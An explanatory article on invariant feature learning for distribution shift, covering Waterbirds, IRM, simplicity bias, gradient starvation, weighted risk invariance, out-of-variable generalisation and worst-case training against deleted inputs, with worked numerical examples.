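# Invariant feature learning when the invariant features are missing at test time

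## What is an invariant feature, and what do methods that learn them assume?

Invariant feature learning is a family of machine-learning methods for models that must work on data from new sources. A hospital group might train a tumour detector on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then use it at another, or ecologists might train an animal classifier on photographs from some camera traps and then use it with new ones. The methods try to make the model predict only from invariant features, which are properties of the input whose relation to the right answer stays the same across sources.

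Statisticians describe a source of data by its distribution, meaning how probable each pairing of an input X with a label Y is. The training distribution supplies the examples a model learns from and the test distribution supplies the inputs it meets afterwards. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. On each example a model f has a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and its risk under a distribution is the expected loss:

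R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody knows the distribution, so the ordinary training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual justification: if training and test data come from the same distribution, this average converges to the risk as examples accumulate, so a model with a low average loss will also do well in use. If the distributions differ, the average converges to the risk on the training distribution rather than the test distribution, and more examples from the same source do not correct this.

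### Birds on the wrong background

The standard illustration is an image dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenery, either ocean and lakes or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95 per cent of the waterbirds sit on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land, and the other counts follow, roughly, from the 95/5 split:

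| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | about 1,064 | 56 |
| Landbird | about 184 | about 3,491 |

Each cell is a group, a set of examples that share a label and a background. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95 per cent of the training images and wrong on every image in two of the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set, so the same rule would be right on half of the test images.

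Real networks do better than that rule, but they share its weakness. Trained with ERM and standard settings, a ResNet-50 (a common image network, here pretrained on other photographs) fitted every training group perfectly. Its test accuracy was 97.3 per cent on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0 per cent on its worst group. The 56-image group makes up just 1.2 per cent of the training set, so misclassifying every bird in that group would lower the average by little more than one point. Much work on distribution shift therefore reports worst-group accuracy.

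*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out a known fault in the dataset, where three landbird species are mislabelled as "waterbird". Some of the errors counted in worst-group scores on the original data are therefore probably due to wrong labels.

### New environments and new proportions

An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treats the training and test data as mixtures of environments with different weights. This gives two kinds of problem, depending on how the weights change.

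In domain generalisation, the test environments do not appear in training. One WILDS dataset has tissue slides from five hospitals, and another has about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps. In each, the test data come from hospitals or cameras not used in training. The usual score is the average error in the new environments. In subpopulation shift, as in Waterbirds, every test environment occurs in training and only the proportions change, so the usual score is the error in the worst environment. Some problems combine both kinds of shift. For satellite images labelled by land use, Koh and colleagues test on later years than those in training (new environments) but on the same regions of the world (old environments, of unequal size). In their example, a model reached 55.3 per cent accuracy in the Americas and 32.8 per cent in Africa.

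Under subpopulation shift, the training set contains examples of every group in the test set, even if some are rare, and a method can give the rare ones more weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this by minimising the loss on the worst group. In domain generalisation, the training set has no examples from the test domain, so a method needs an assumption about what will stay the same there. The invariance condition is one way to state such an assumption.

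### The invariance condition

A feature is a property of the input, such as a bird's beak, its tail or the water behind it. Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, divide features into two sorts. A set of features Z is invariant if the expected label, given the values of those features, is equal in every training environment. For any two environments e and e′ and any value z,

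Eₑ[Y | Z = z] = Eₑ′[Y | Z = z]

A spurious feature is one whose correlation with the label changes between environments.

In Waterbirds, the background fails this condition. The training and test collections can be treated as two environments, with Y equal to 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. Among training images with a water background, about 1,064 of 1,248 show a waterbird, so the expected label given "water" is 0.85. In the test collection, the background carries no information about the label, so the expected label given "water" is the overall share of waterbirds, about 0.23 if the mix of species is as in training. The background is spurious because this expected label changes between the two collections. The shape of a pelican goes with the label "waterbird" in both.

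(The condition concerns environments and not groups in the Waterbirds sense. Every example in such a group has the same label, so the expected label is fixed at 0 or 1 whatever the features are, and no feature could satisfy the condition across all four groups.)

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small numerical example of what a predictor loses by being invariant. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise that also has variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y by linear regression, using two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20.

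- From X₁ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments.
- From X₂ alone, it is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second.
- From both together, X₁ gets 0.09 and X₂ gets 0.91 in the first; in the second they get 0.05 and 0.95.

Only the regression on X₁ is invariant. ERM on the pooled data would put nearly all its weight on X₂, because X₂ is a much less noisy copy of Y. In the first environment, the regression on both variables has a mean squared error of 0.91, while the invariant regression has one of 10. But if a test environment fixes X₂ at one million, which the set-up permits, the regression on both variables predicts values around 900,000, while the regression on X₁ is exactly as accurate as before. The invariant predictor thus gives up much of its accuracy in training for protection against a change that may not happen.

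An invariant feature is not necessarily useful for prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a predictor that uses no features is perfectly invariant but nearly useless. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, point out that a preprocessing artefact or a shared background pattern can be stable across every training environment and still contribute nothing to the prediction. The invariance condition also applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment, because otherwise there is nothing to compare.

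An image model has to extract features from pixels. Researchers usually split the network f into an encoder g, which turns the raw input into a list of numbers, and a classifier h, often just the last layer, which turns those numbers into a label, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). A network can miss a feature in either part. The encoder may not compute anything that responds to a bird's tail, or it may compute such a number and the classifier may give it almost no weight. The two failures look alike in the model's predictions, but retraining the last layer can fix only the second.

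### Invariant risk minimisation and its reputation

The method that gave the field much of its vocabulary is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. They ask for an encoder on top of which one and the same classifier is the best possible classifier in every training environment. Writing Rₑ for the risk in environment e, the problem is to choose g and h so as to minimise the sum of Rₑ(h∘g) over the training environments, subject to the constraint that, for each e separately, no other classifier h′ would make Rₑ(h′∘g) smaller. An encoder that passes on the background fails the constraint if the training environments pair birds with backgrounds in different proportions, because each environment then favours its own classifier. The constraint contains an optimisation problem for every environment, which is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky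 and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. Their practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and minimises the sum over environments of

Rₑ(f) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·f)‖², evaluated at w = 1

The gradient is zero when slightly rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in that environment, and λ sets how much weight this condition gets relative to accuracy.

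The principle behind IRM has held up better than the algorithm. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) lists early objections: carefully tuned ERM often beat IRM across several benchmarks, IRMv1 misses invariances that the full problem would capture, and a near-optimal solution of IRMv1 can do no better than ERM in environments unlike the training ones. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a search for the worst test environment compatible with the training data and an assumed causal graph, instead of using a single held-out environment. IRM did much worse there than in the originally reported tests. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which accompanies a software library for data from mixed sources, cites a case study on language data in which IRM gained little over ERM. It adds that the results depend on the sample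 size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the exact invariance constraint is hard to enforce, and benchmark studies suggest that model selection and data coverage can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

Researchers still use IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text classification, using training sets built so that shortcuts vary in strength between environments, because IRM depends on that variation. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 IRM paper, defends invariance more broadly in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), arguing that it is a better mark of truth than the likelihood that language models learn to maximise. *DivIL* (2025) describes a different problem, which it calls over-invariance. When there are few training environments, a model trained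 for invariance can miss minor invariant features because it treats them as spurious.

### The guarantee, and the assumption inside it

Kim and colleagues trace the theoretical case for invariant learning to *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015). Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study regression, where the input is a list of variables. They assume that some subset S of the variables is invariant in a stronger sense than the one above, meaning that the whole distribution of Y given the variables in S, not just its mean, is the same in all training environments. This relaxes an older assumption, covariate shift, which requires the same of the full list of variables. They also assume that the distribution of Y given S stays the same in the test environment. Their predictor is then the expected value of Y given only the variables in S.

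They prove that no predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error than the invariant predictor, where the worst case is over all test distributions that keep the relation between S and Y intact. The main theorem is for linear relations, and a second version covers continuous functions in general. The proof considers any rival predictor that also uses some of the remaining variables. For each permitted test distribution, there is a second one in which S and Y behave exactly as before but the remaining variables are independent of both. It is also permitted, since the relation between S and Y has not changed. The remaining variables carry no information about Y in this second distribution, so the rival does at least as badly there as the invariant predictor, whose error is the same under both distributions. The rival's worst-case error therefore cannot be smaller than the invariant predictor's.

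This result concerns the worst case, and the results on average are more mixed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues work out an example with one extra variable that depends on Y through a coefficient that varies randomly between environments. If the coefficient averages zero, pooling all the data and using every variable is never better on average than the invariant predictor. Otherwise, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to do better on average only if the environments differ enough. Their experiments fit this. On a dataset of schools, the invariant method did as well as pooling, perhaps because the schools were too similar. On yeast, they predicted the activity of one gene from others and tested on samples in which one of the predictor genes had been deleted. Pooling did well when the deleted gene was a cause of the target, but made more severe mistakes than the invariant method in the 269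 cases where it was not.

These methods depend on the assumption that a subset of variables that is invariant across the training environments will stay invariant in the test environment. One can check on training data whether a subset is invariant across the training environments, but not whether it will stay invariant at test time. Several subsets may pass the check, with no sign of which will hold up later. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call the assumption strong, and believe that nothing substantial can be proved about domain generalisation without one like it.

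The second part of the assumption, which Kim and colleagues make explicit, is that the invariant features of the training environments also exist in the test environment. The predictor needs the values of the variables in S to compute the expected value of Y given those variables. A table of gene activity always contains these values, but a photograph of a bird standing in water may not show its feet. A model that cannot see the feet cannot use their relation to the kind of bird, even if that relation is the same in every environment. Counting "hidden" as another value of the feature does not restore the guarantee if the feet were visible in every training image, because the training data then contain no expected label for that value.

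## Why can a model that relies only on invariant features still fail?

Suppose a bird's feet, beak and tail each show whether it is a waterbird or a landbird, in every environment, and every training photograph shows all three. Kim and colleagues use this example to explain why the training problem has more than one solution. They define an invariant mechanism as an encoder and a classifier that predict from some subset of the invariant features and reach the lowest possible worst-environment risk in training. A classifier that uses only the feet and one that uses the feet, beak and tail both meet this definition. Each is right on every training image, so each has zero error in every environment, and the two score the same on ERM's average risk and group DRO's worst-case risk. (Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, never quite reaches zero, but scaling up either classifier's outputs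 brings it as close as one likes.) They also both satisfy the IRM constraint, since no other classifier could do better in any environment. Their performance differs only when a photograph hides the feet.

The tie is exact only if each feature determines the label by itself. If each feature pointed to the wrong label in 10 per cent of images, independently of the others, the feet alone would give 90 per cent accuracy and a majority vote of all three would give 97.2 per cent, so training would favour the vote. Kim and colleagues also state that the invariance condition holds for any subset of the invariant features, but this requires a further assumption. Suppose Y = Z₁ + Z₂ in every environment, with Z₁ and Z₂ independent, and the mean of Z₂ is 0 in one environment and 1 in another. The pair satisfies the condition, but the expected label given Z₁ alone is Z₁ in the first environment and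 Z₁ + 1 in the second. Neither problem arises when each feature is enough on its own. Large networks often come close to a tie even without this, because they can fit their training images perfectly, as the ResNet-50 did on Waterbirds.

### What a hidden feature costs

Some simple arithmetic gives the size of the loss. Suppose that half of the test birds are waterbirds, that each feature is hidden in 40 per cent of test images independently of the others, and that the model guesses when it sees none of the features it uses. A model that uses k features then guesses in a share 0.4ᵏ of the images and gets half of those wrong:

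accuracy = 1 − ½ · 0.4ᵏ

This gives 80 per cent with one feature, 92 per cent with two and 96.8 per cent with three. If the three features are always hidden together, the second and third add nothing. In the table's intermediate case, half of the images follow the independent pattern and the other half show either all the features or none.

| Features used | Hidden independently | Mixed | Always hidden together |
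|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 88.4% | 80% |

All of the gain comes from images where one useful feature is hidden and another is visible. Kim and colleagues name noise, cropping and occlusion as causes of missing features, and these probably differ in how much they hide at once. Water covers a duck's feet but leaves its beak visible, while thick reeds may cover the whole bird.

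The assumption that the model guesses when the feet are hidden may be too optimistic. If every training image showed the feet, then every training image without webbed feet showed a landbird, and the network may also classify birds with hidden feet as landbirds. The feet-only model would then get every landbird right but only 60 per cent of the waterbirds, even though its average accuracy would still be 80 per cent.

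How a model combines its features also matters. One rule labels an image "waterbird" if at least one of the feet, beak and tail visibly belongs to a waterbird, while another requires all three. If the features are hidden independently, the first rule finds 93.6 per cent of the waterbirds and the second finds 21.6 per cent (0.6³). Both rules use all three features and are right on every training image, so low training error does not show that a model will still work when one of its features disappears.

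Training images with hidden features would favour the three-feature model over the feet-only model. If features were hidden as often in training as in the test, the feet-only model would get 20 per cent of the training images wrong and the three-feature model 3.2 per cent. But if each feature were hidden in only 1 per cent of training images, the feet-only model would get 0.5 per cent of the training images wrong, and a large network could remove that error by memorising those images.

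### Simplicity bias

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the training algorithm determines which one the network reaches. Gradient descent tends to reach solutions that use the simplest predictive feature and neglect the rest, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduces datasets to measure how strong this bias is. It defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if one class has positive values and the other has negative values, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

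Shah and colleagues' best-known dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small colour photograph. In one class the digit is a zero and the photograph shows a car; in the other the digit is a one and the photograph shows a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart, but the digit is much easier to use. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs, and all four reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that half no longer had any relation to the label. Replacing the photographs hardly changed the networks' outputs, but replacing the digits left the outputs unrelated to the label. Networks trained on the pairs would therefore do no better than chance on a test set that hid the digits, even though one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per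 cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The bias can persist even when the easy feature is less predictive. In another experiment, the inputs had one simple but noisy feature that allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, and 49 harder features that each allowed 100 per cent. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on the test data and relied only on the noisy feature, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Without the noisy feature, networks of the same sizes learned the harder ones from the same number of examples and reached 100 per cent. Ensembles did not solve the problem, because separately trained networks all relied on the simplest feature.

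Shah and colleagues also prove a small version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs contain one simple feature and one that needs a bent boundary, and the rest is noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the harder one by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The weights on the harder feature have barely moved from their starting values.

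These results do not depend on whether the simple feature is spurious. Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features are often simple, which would explain why networks pick up backgrounds so readily. But even if a method stops a network from using the background, the network can still favor whichever of the feet, beak and tail is simplest.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation for why models neglect harder features involves the size of the gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to features of different strength.

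Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be the network's output. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the network's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope with respect to m has size

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

The probability that the network gives to the wrong label multiplies the gradient of every weight. At the start of training, the margin is about 0 and this probability is 0.5. The easy feature has a stronger effect on the output, so its weights grow faster and soon push the margin up. At a margin of 5, the probability is 0.0067, about 1/75 of its starting value. The harder feature is as informative as before, but the gradient for learning it has shrunk by the same factor.

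This effect can be large, as in the two-weight model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ = 3y is the easy feature and x₂ = y is the harder one. If both weights start at zero, w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂ under gradient descent with very small steps. Since x₁ is also three times as large as x₂, it contributes nine times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 5, x₁ accounts for 4.5 of it and x₂ for 0.5. If the easy feature is missing from a test input (x₁ = 0), the margin falls to 0.5 and the model gives the right label a probability of 62 per cent. The model would have reached a margin of 2.6 and a probability of 93 per cent if it had been trained on x₂ alone for the same time.

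The prediction in this example is still correct after x₁ disappears, because nothing else affects the output. In a real network, noise or a spurious feature could easily reverse it. A background that shifted the margin by −1 would reverse the prediction if the margin were 0.5, but not if it were 2.6.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation in terms of the trained network. One feature starves another if making it stronger reduces the network's final response to the other. The two-weight model has this property when the loss includes weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). At the optimum, the harder feature's contribution to the margin is

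w₂x₂y = 1 / (λ(1 + eᵐ))

A stronger easy feature raises m, which reduces the contribution of the harder feature. Pezeshki and colleagues prove a corresponding result for two classes and two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. Their proof applies to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Their "features" are directions computed from the network's gradients on the training set, so the theorem supports the mechanism but does not predict whether a particular network will neglect beaks or tails.

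In their simplest experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane, arranged in two curved classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

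They also tested whether stopping the margin from growing would let a network learn more. Their method, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared outputs, which discourages large margins. They applied it to Colored MNIST, where a digit's shape has a stable relation to the label but its colour does not. Colour agrees with the label in 80 or 90 per cent of training images, depending on the environment, and in 10 per cent of test images. Label noise limits a perfect shape-based classifier to 75 per cent accuracy. On the test images, ERM scored 23.7 per cent and spectral decoupling 68.4 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey images.

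When Pezeshki and colleagues blanked out the digits and left only the misleading colour, both networks scored 9.4 per cent. The network trained with spectral decoupling had therefore learned both colour and shape, but it was less confident about colour. The scores in this comparison overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because every method's settings were chosen using the test environment.

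Pezeshki and colleagues argue that starvation can also be useful, because failing to learn the weaker features may protect the network from overfitting when the dominant feature is present and reliable in the test data.

### Does the bias still hold?

Later work supports the existence of simplicity bias but gives reasons to doubt that it is always as extreme as on MNIST-CIFAR. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues rigorously defined features for one-hidden-layer networks and established that these networks have the bias. They note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data, where features are easier to define. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise points out that earlier measures depended on carefully controlled datasets, and distinguishes the bias's role in different types of image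 task.

A network can also hold information that its predictions do not use. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, trained a three-layer network on the combined digits and photographs. They then fitted a new last layer to predict the class of the photograph, using data in which digit and photograph were unrelated. The new layer had an error of 12.7 per cent, or 10.2 per cent with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours flat minima. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the encoder had kept much of the information about the photograph. It may not have learned all of this from the labels, since even an untrained encoder preserves some information about its input.

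*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to MNIST-CIFAR and takes the top ranks of a spectral decomposition as a network's most important features. It reports that, by this measure, networks generally do respond to the photograph, which seems to contradict the original conclusion. The two findings are compatible if the network contains information about the photograph but the digit dominates its full output. When test images lack the digit, the original result still describes what the network will do without further training, but the newer results suggest that some of the missing ability may be recoverable.

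More data may help in some cases. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimizes the total length of a description of the model and a description of the labels given the model. As a rough illustration, suppose a complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but shortens the description of the labels by 0.1 bits per training example. It becomes worth using at 10,000 examples. In the paper's experiments, networks on a semi-synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts. By the same reasoning, more data would not help with the feet, beak and tail. If the feet already determine every label, adding the beak does not shorten the description of the labels, however many examples there are.

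The architecture also contributes to the simplicity bias. Earlier findings trace the bias to ReLU, the function that most networks apply to each unit's output, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on these findings and describes an automatic search for better functions. On image tasks, the search found functions almost identical to ReLU and its common relatives, but it found better ones for shortcut learning, tabular data and regression. A bias towards simple functions can therefore help ordinary image accuracy but do harm when the simplest feature is absent or misleading.

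The strongest demonstrations of simplicity bias all pair an easy feature with a much harder one, such as a digit with a photograph of a truck. A beak and a tail are both small shapes that vary a good deal, so a network might well learn something about each. Simplicity bias still creates a serious risk that a network will rely on one feature, but how much a given network neglects the others has to be measured.

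### Hidden features, shifted features and variables never seen together

In a test environment, a feature can be missing, its values can be more or less common than in training, or the recorded variables can be entirely different. These conditions need different remedies, though papers on distribution shift sometimes mention them together.

| Condition | What the training data contain | What is different in the test data |
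|---|---|---|
| Hidden feature | Feet, beak, tail and label in the same images | Some images do not show the feet |
| Shifted feature | Smoking status and diagnosis from several hospitals | The share of smokers |
| Variables never seen together | Lifestyle, blood test and diagnosis | Genomic data are new, and lifestyle data are missing |

When a feature is hidden, the training set already contains what a model needs, because it shows the beak and the tail with the correct label. In a table of measurements, an empty cell marks a missing value, and an analyst can fill it in with an estimate or use a model fitted to the remaining columns. A photograph has no such marker for the feet, so the network has to work out from the pixels that they are out of view and rely on something else.

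A model that relies on an invariant feature can perform worse when the feature's values become more or less common, even if the feature is visible in every input. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) call this change in frequency invariant covariate shift in *Weighted Risk Invariance*. In their example, the share of smokers differs between hospitals, while the probability of lung cancer given smoking status stays the same. A model that uses only smoking status still gives each patient the right probability given that status, but its average loss can differ between hospitals.

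Methods that look for invariance by comparing losses can penalise an invariant model. One of them, VREx, penalises differences in risk between environments. Suppose an invariant model has a loss of 0.1 on non-smokers and 0.4 on smokers, whose diagnosis is harder to predict. A hospital with 20 per cent smokers has a risk of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, and one with 60 per cent smokers has a risk of 0.28. VREx penalises the model for this difference and might select one that uses a spurious feature to even out the losses.

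Weighted risk invariance (WRI) corrects the comparison by weighting each example in one environment by how common its invariant features are in the other. For environments i and j, Wong and colleagues define

Rᵢⱼ(f) = Eᵢ[pⱼ(x_inv) · ℓ(f(x), y)]

where Eᵢ is the average over environment i and pⱼ(x_inv) is the density of the invariant features in environment j. They then minimise

Σᵢ Rᵢ(f) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Rᵢⱼ(f) − Rⱼᵢ(f))²

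The weighted risk is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.08 in the first hospital and 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 in the second, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is zero for any model that uses only invariant features, because each type of patient has the same total weight in both hospitals.

For linear regression, Wong and colleagues prove the converse, that a model with equal weighted risks must put no weight on spurious features. The proof requires more environments than spurious dimensions, and it excludes degenerate cases. They show that these cases almost never occur when the weights are ratios of densities, and conjecture the same for other weights, including the plain densities in their practical method. That method must estimate the densities while still learning which features are invariant, and it is not guaranteed to converge.

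Wong and colleagues' main test uses a version of Colored MNIST in which some digits have noisier labels than others. When the mix of digits also differed between environments, WRI reached 74.7 per cent accuracy, against 61.3 for IRM, 58.2 for VREx and 51.1 for ERM. When the mix was the same, WRI reached 75.1 per cent and IRM and VREx rose to about 67, so the shift hurt those two methods but left WRI almost unaffected. On five collections of real images, WRI's advantage mostly disappeared: it averaged 62.5 per cent, against 62.0 for ERM. They chose their models using validation data from the test environments.

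WRI does not solve the problem of hidden features, because reweighting cannot create examples of birds with hidden feet if every training image shows the feet. The estimated densities could in principle be used to flag such images. When Wong and colleagues used them to detect mirrored digits, they scored 0.595, where chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. The other methods' confidence scores achieved between 0.525 and 0.565.

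**Variables never seen together.** Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, study test environments whose variables never all appear together in any one training environment. In their example, lab A records lifestyle (X₁), a blood test (X₂) and whether the patient has a disease (Y). Lab B records the same blood test and genomic data (X₃), but not the disease, which it wants to predict. Lab B's lack of lifestyle data is the hidden-feature problem, which it can handle by averaging lab A's predictions over lifestyles. The genomic data are harder to use because nobody has recorded them together with the disease.

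The two labs' best predictors must agree on average for each result of the blood test. Guo and colleagues prove that this does not determine lab B's predictor, since infinitely many predictors satisfy the condition and they can differ by any amount. Lab A's prediction errors contain the additional information needed. Lab A did not measure the genomic differences among its patients, but those differences still affected the disease and so contributed to the errors.

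To use this, Guo and colleagues assume that X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent causes of Y, with added noise ε. Let f_A be lab A's best predictor, μ₃ the mean of X₃, and D the rate at which Y changes with X₃ for given x₁ and x₂. To a first approximation, lab A's error is D · (X₃ − μ₃) + ε. Cubing the error and averaging gives

E[(Y − f_A)³ | x₁, x₂] = D³ · E[(X₃ − μ₃)³] + E[ε³]

The last term is zero if the noise is normally distributed. Lab A can estimate the left-hand side from its errors, and lab B can estimate E[(X₃ − μ₃)³] from its genomic data, which leaves D as the only unknown. Squared errors would not work because they include the noise variance and lose the sign of D. Lab B then predicts the disease by averaging f_A(x₁, x₂) + D(x₁, x₂) · (x₃ − μ₃) over the lifestyles in lab A.

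The method is exact when Y is linear in X₃ for any fixed x₁ and x₂, although the slope may vary with x₁ and x₂. X₃ must also have a skewed distribution, because if it is symmetric around its mean, E[(X₃ − μ₃)³] is zero and the equation contains no information about D. Another unmeasured cause with a skewed distribution would distort the result, because its effect would be part of the same errors.

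Guo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with skewed inputs. On functions with interactions between pairs of variables, its mean squared error was 0.31, close to the 0.26 of a predictor trained on complete data from lab B. Filling in the missing variable with its mean gave 0.48, and using the blood test alone gave 0.80. The method did less well when the simulated function contained a strong curved effect of X₃. In one such set, its error was 0.67, compared with 0.18 for the complete-data predictor. Training directly on complete records from lab B became the better choice once about 100 were available. Guo and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and do not claim to have a robust method for real data.

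## What would it mean to learn enough invariant features?

To cope with hidden features, a model has to predict well from the features that are still visible. Researchers first studied this problem for inputs made up of separate measurements, such as the word counts of an email or the readings of several sensors. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) examines how to train a classifier without knowing which measurements will be missing later. For example, a camera may lose a few pixels over the years, or a word that marked spam in the training emails may disappear from later ones.

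One option is to delete inputs at random during training, but the deletions at test time may follow another pattern. Globerson and Roweis therefore prepared for the worst case. They imagined an adversary who knows the classifier and deletes up to K inputs from each example, choosing the ones whose removal does the most harm.

### The worst-case loss

The classifier is linear. It multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds up the products and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign of the total. If y is the correct class, input j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the margin m, which is the sum of these contributions. The hinge loss is

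[1 − m]₊

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The loss is zero once the margin reaches 1.

Deleting an input means setting it to zero, so the margin falls by exactly that input's contribution. If at least K contributions are positive, the adversary does the most damage by removing the K largest. With s for the sum of those K contributions, the worst-case hinge loss is

[1 − m + s]₊

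Suppose one classifier gets contributions of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1 from three inputs, and another gets 0.6 from each. Both have a margin of 1.8 and a hinge loss of zero, so ordinary training does not favor either. With K = 1, the first classifier's margin falls to 0.3 and its loss rises to 0.7. The second classifier's margin falls to 1.2, but its loss stays at zero.

Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ [1 − mᵢ + sᵢ]₊

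where i runs over the training examples, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and C sets the balance between small weights and low loss. Without sᵢ, this is the objective of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. The difficulty is that each sᵢ is the result of a maximisation over the inputs to delete, and this maximisation sits inside the minimisation over the weights.

Globerson and Roweis get rid of the inner maximisation in two steps. They first let the adversary delete fractions of inputs, as long as the fractions add up to K. This does not help the adversary, because removing all of a large contribution does at least as much damage as removing parts of it and of smaller ones. They then use the duality theory of linear programming to rewrite the maximum as a minimum:

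s = min (K·z + Σⱼ vⱼ), subject to vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ y·wⱼ·xⱼ for every j

z acts as a threshold, and vⱼ is the amount by which contribution j exceeds it. With contributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 and K = 2, a threshold of 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, which is the sum of the two largest contributions. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.2 both give 1.5.

A single minimisation, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, now gives all the weights, thresholds and excesses. Standard software solves such a quadratic program exactly, but the program is large because it needs a separate vⱼ for every input of every example. Globerson and Roweis put the practical limit at around a thousand examples and a thousand inputs.

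They also considered an adversary who must delete the same K inputs from every example, as when a sensor fails permanently. This assumption is less pessimistic, but the adversary's best choice is harder to compute because it depends on all the examples together. The only sure way to find it is to try every set of K inputs. For 10 pixels out of 784, there are about 2 × 10²² sets.

### Tests with deleted inputs

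In a synthetic test, Globerson and Roweis generated examples with 20 inputs and labeled them using a rule that gave the first input a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. They then deleted the first input from test examples with varying probability. The SVM's error rose with this probability, while the error of the robust classifier, trained with K = 1, stayed roughly constant. The test suited the method well because the adversary had chosen the same input in training, for every positive example in which that input was 1.

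The digit test matched the method less closely. Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 4 and 9, using 50 images of each. They used 12 pairs that were fairly difficult for an SVM and randomly deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image. The robust classifier lost less accuracy than the SVM as more pixels were deleted.

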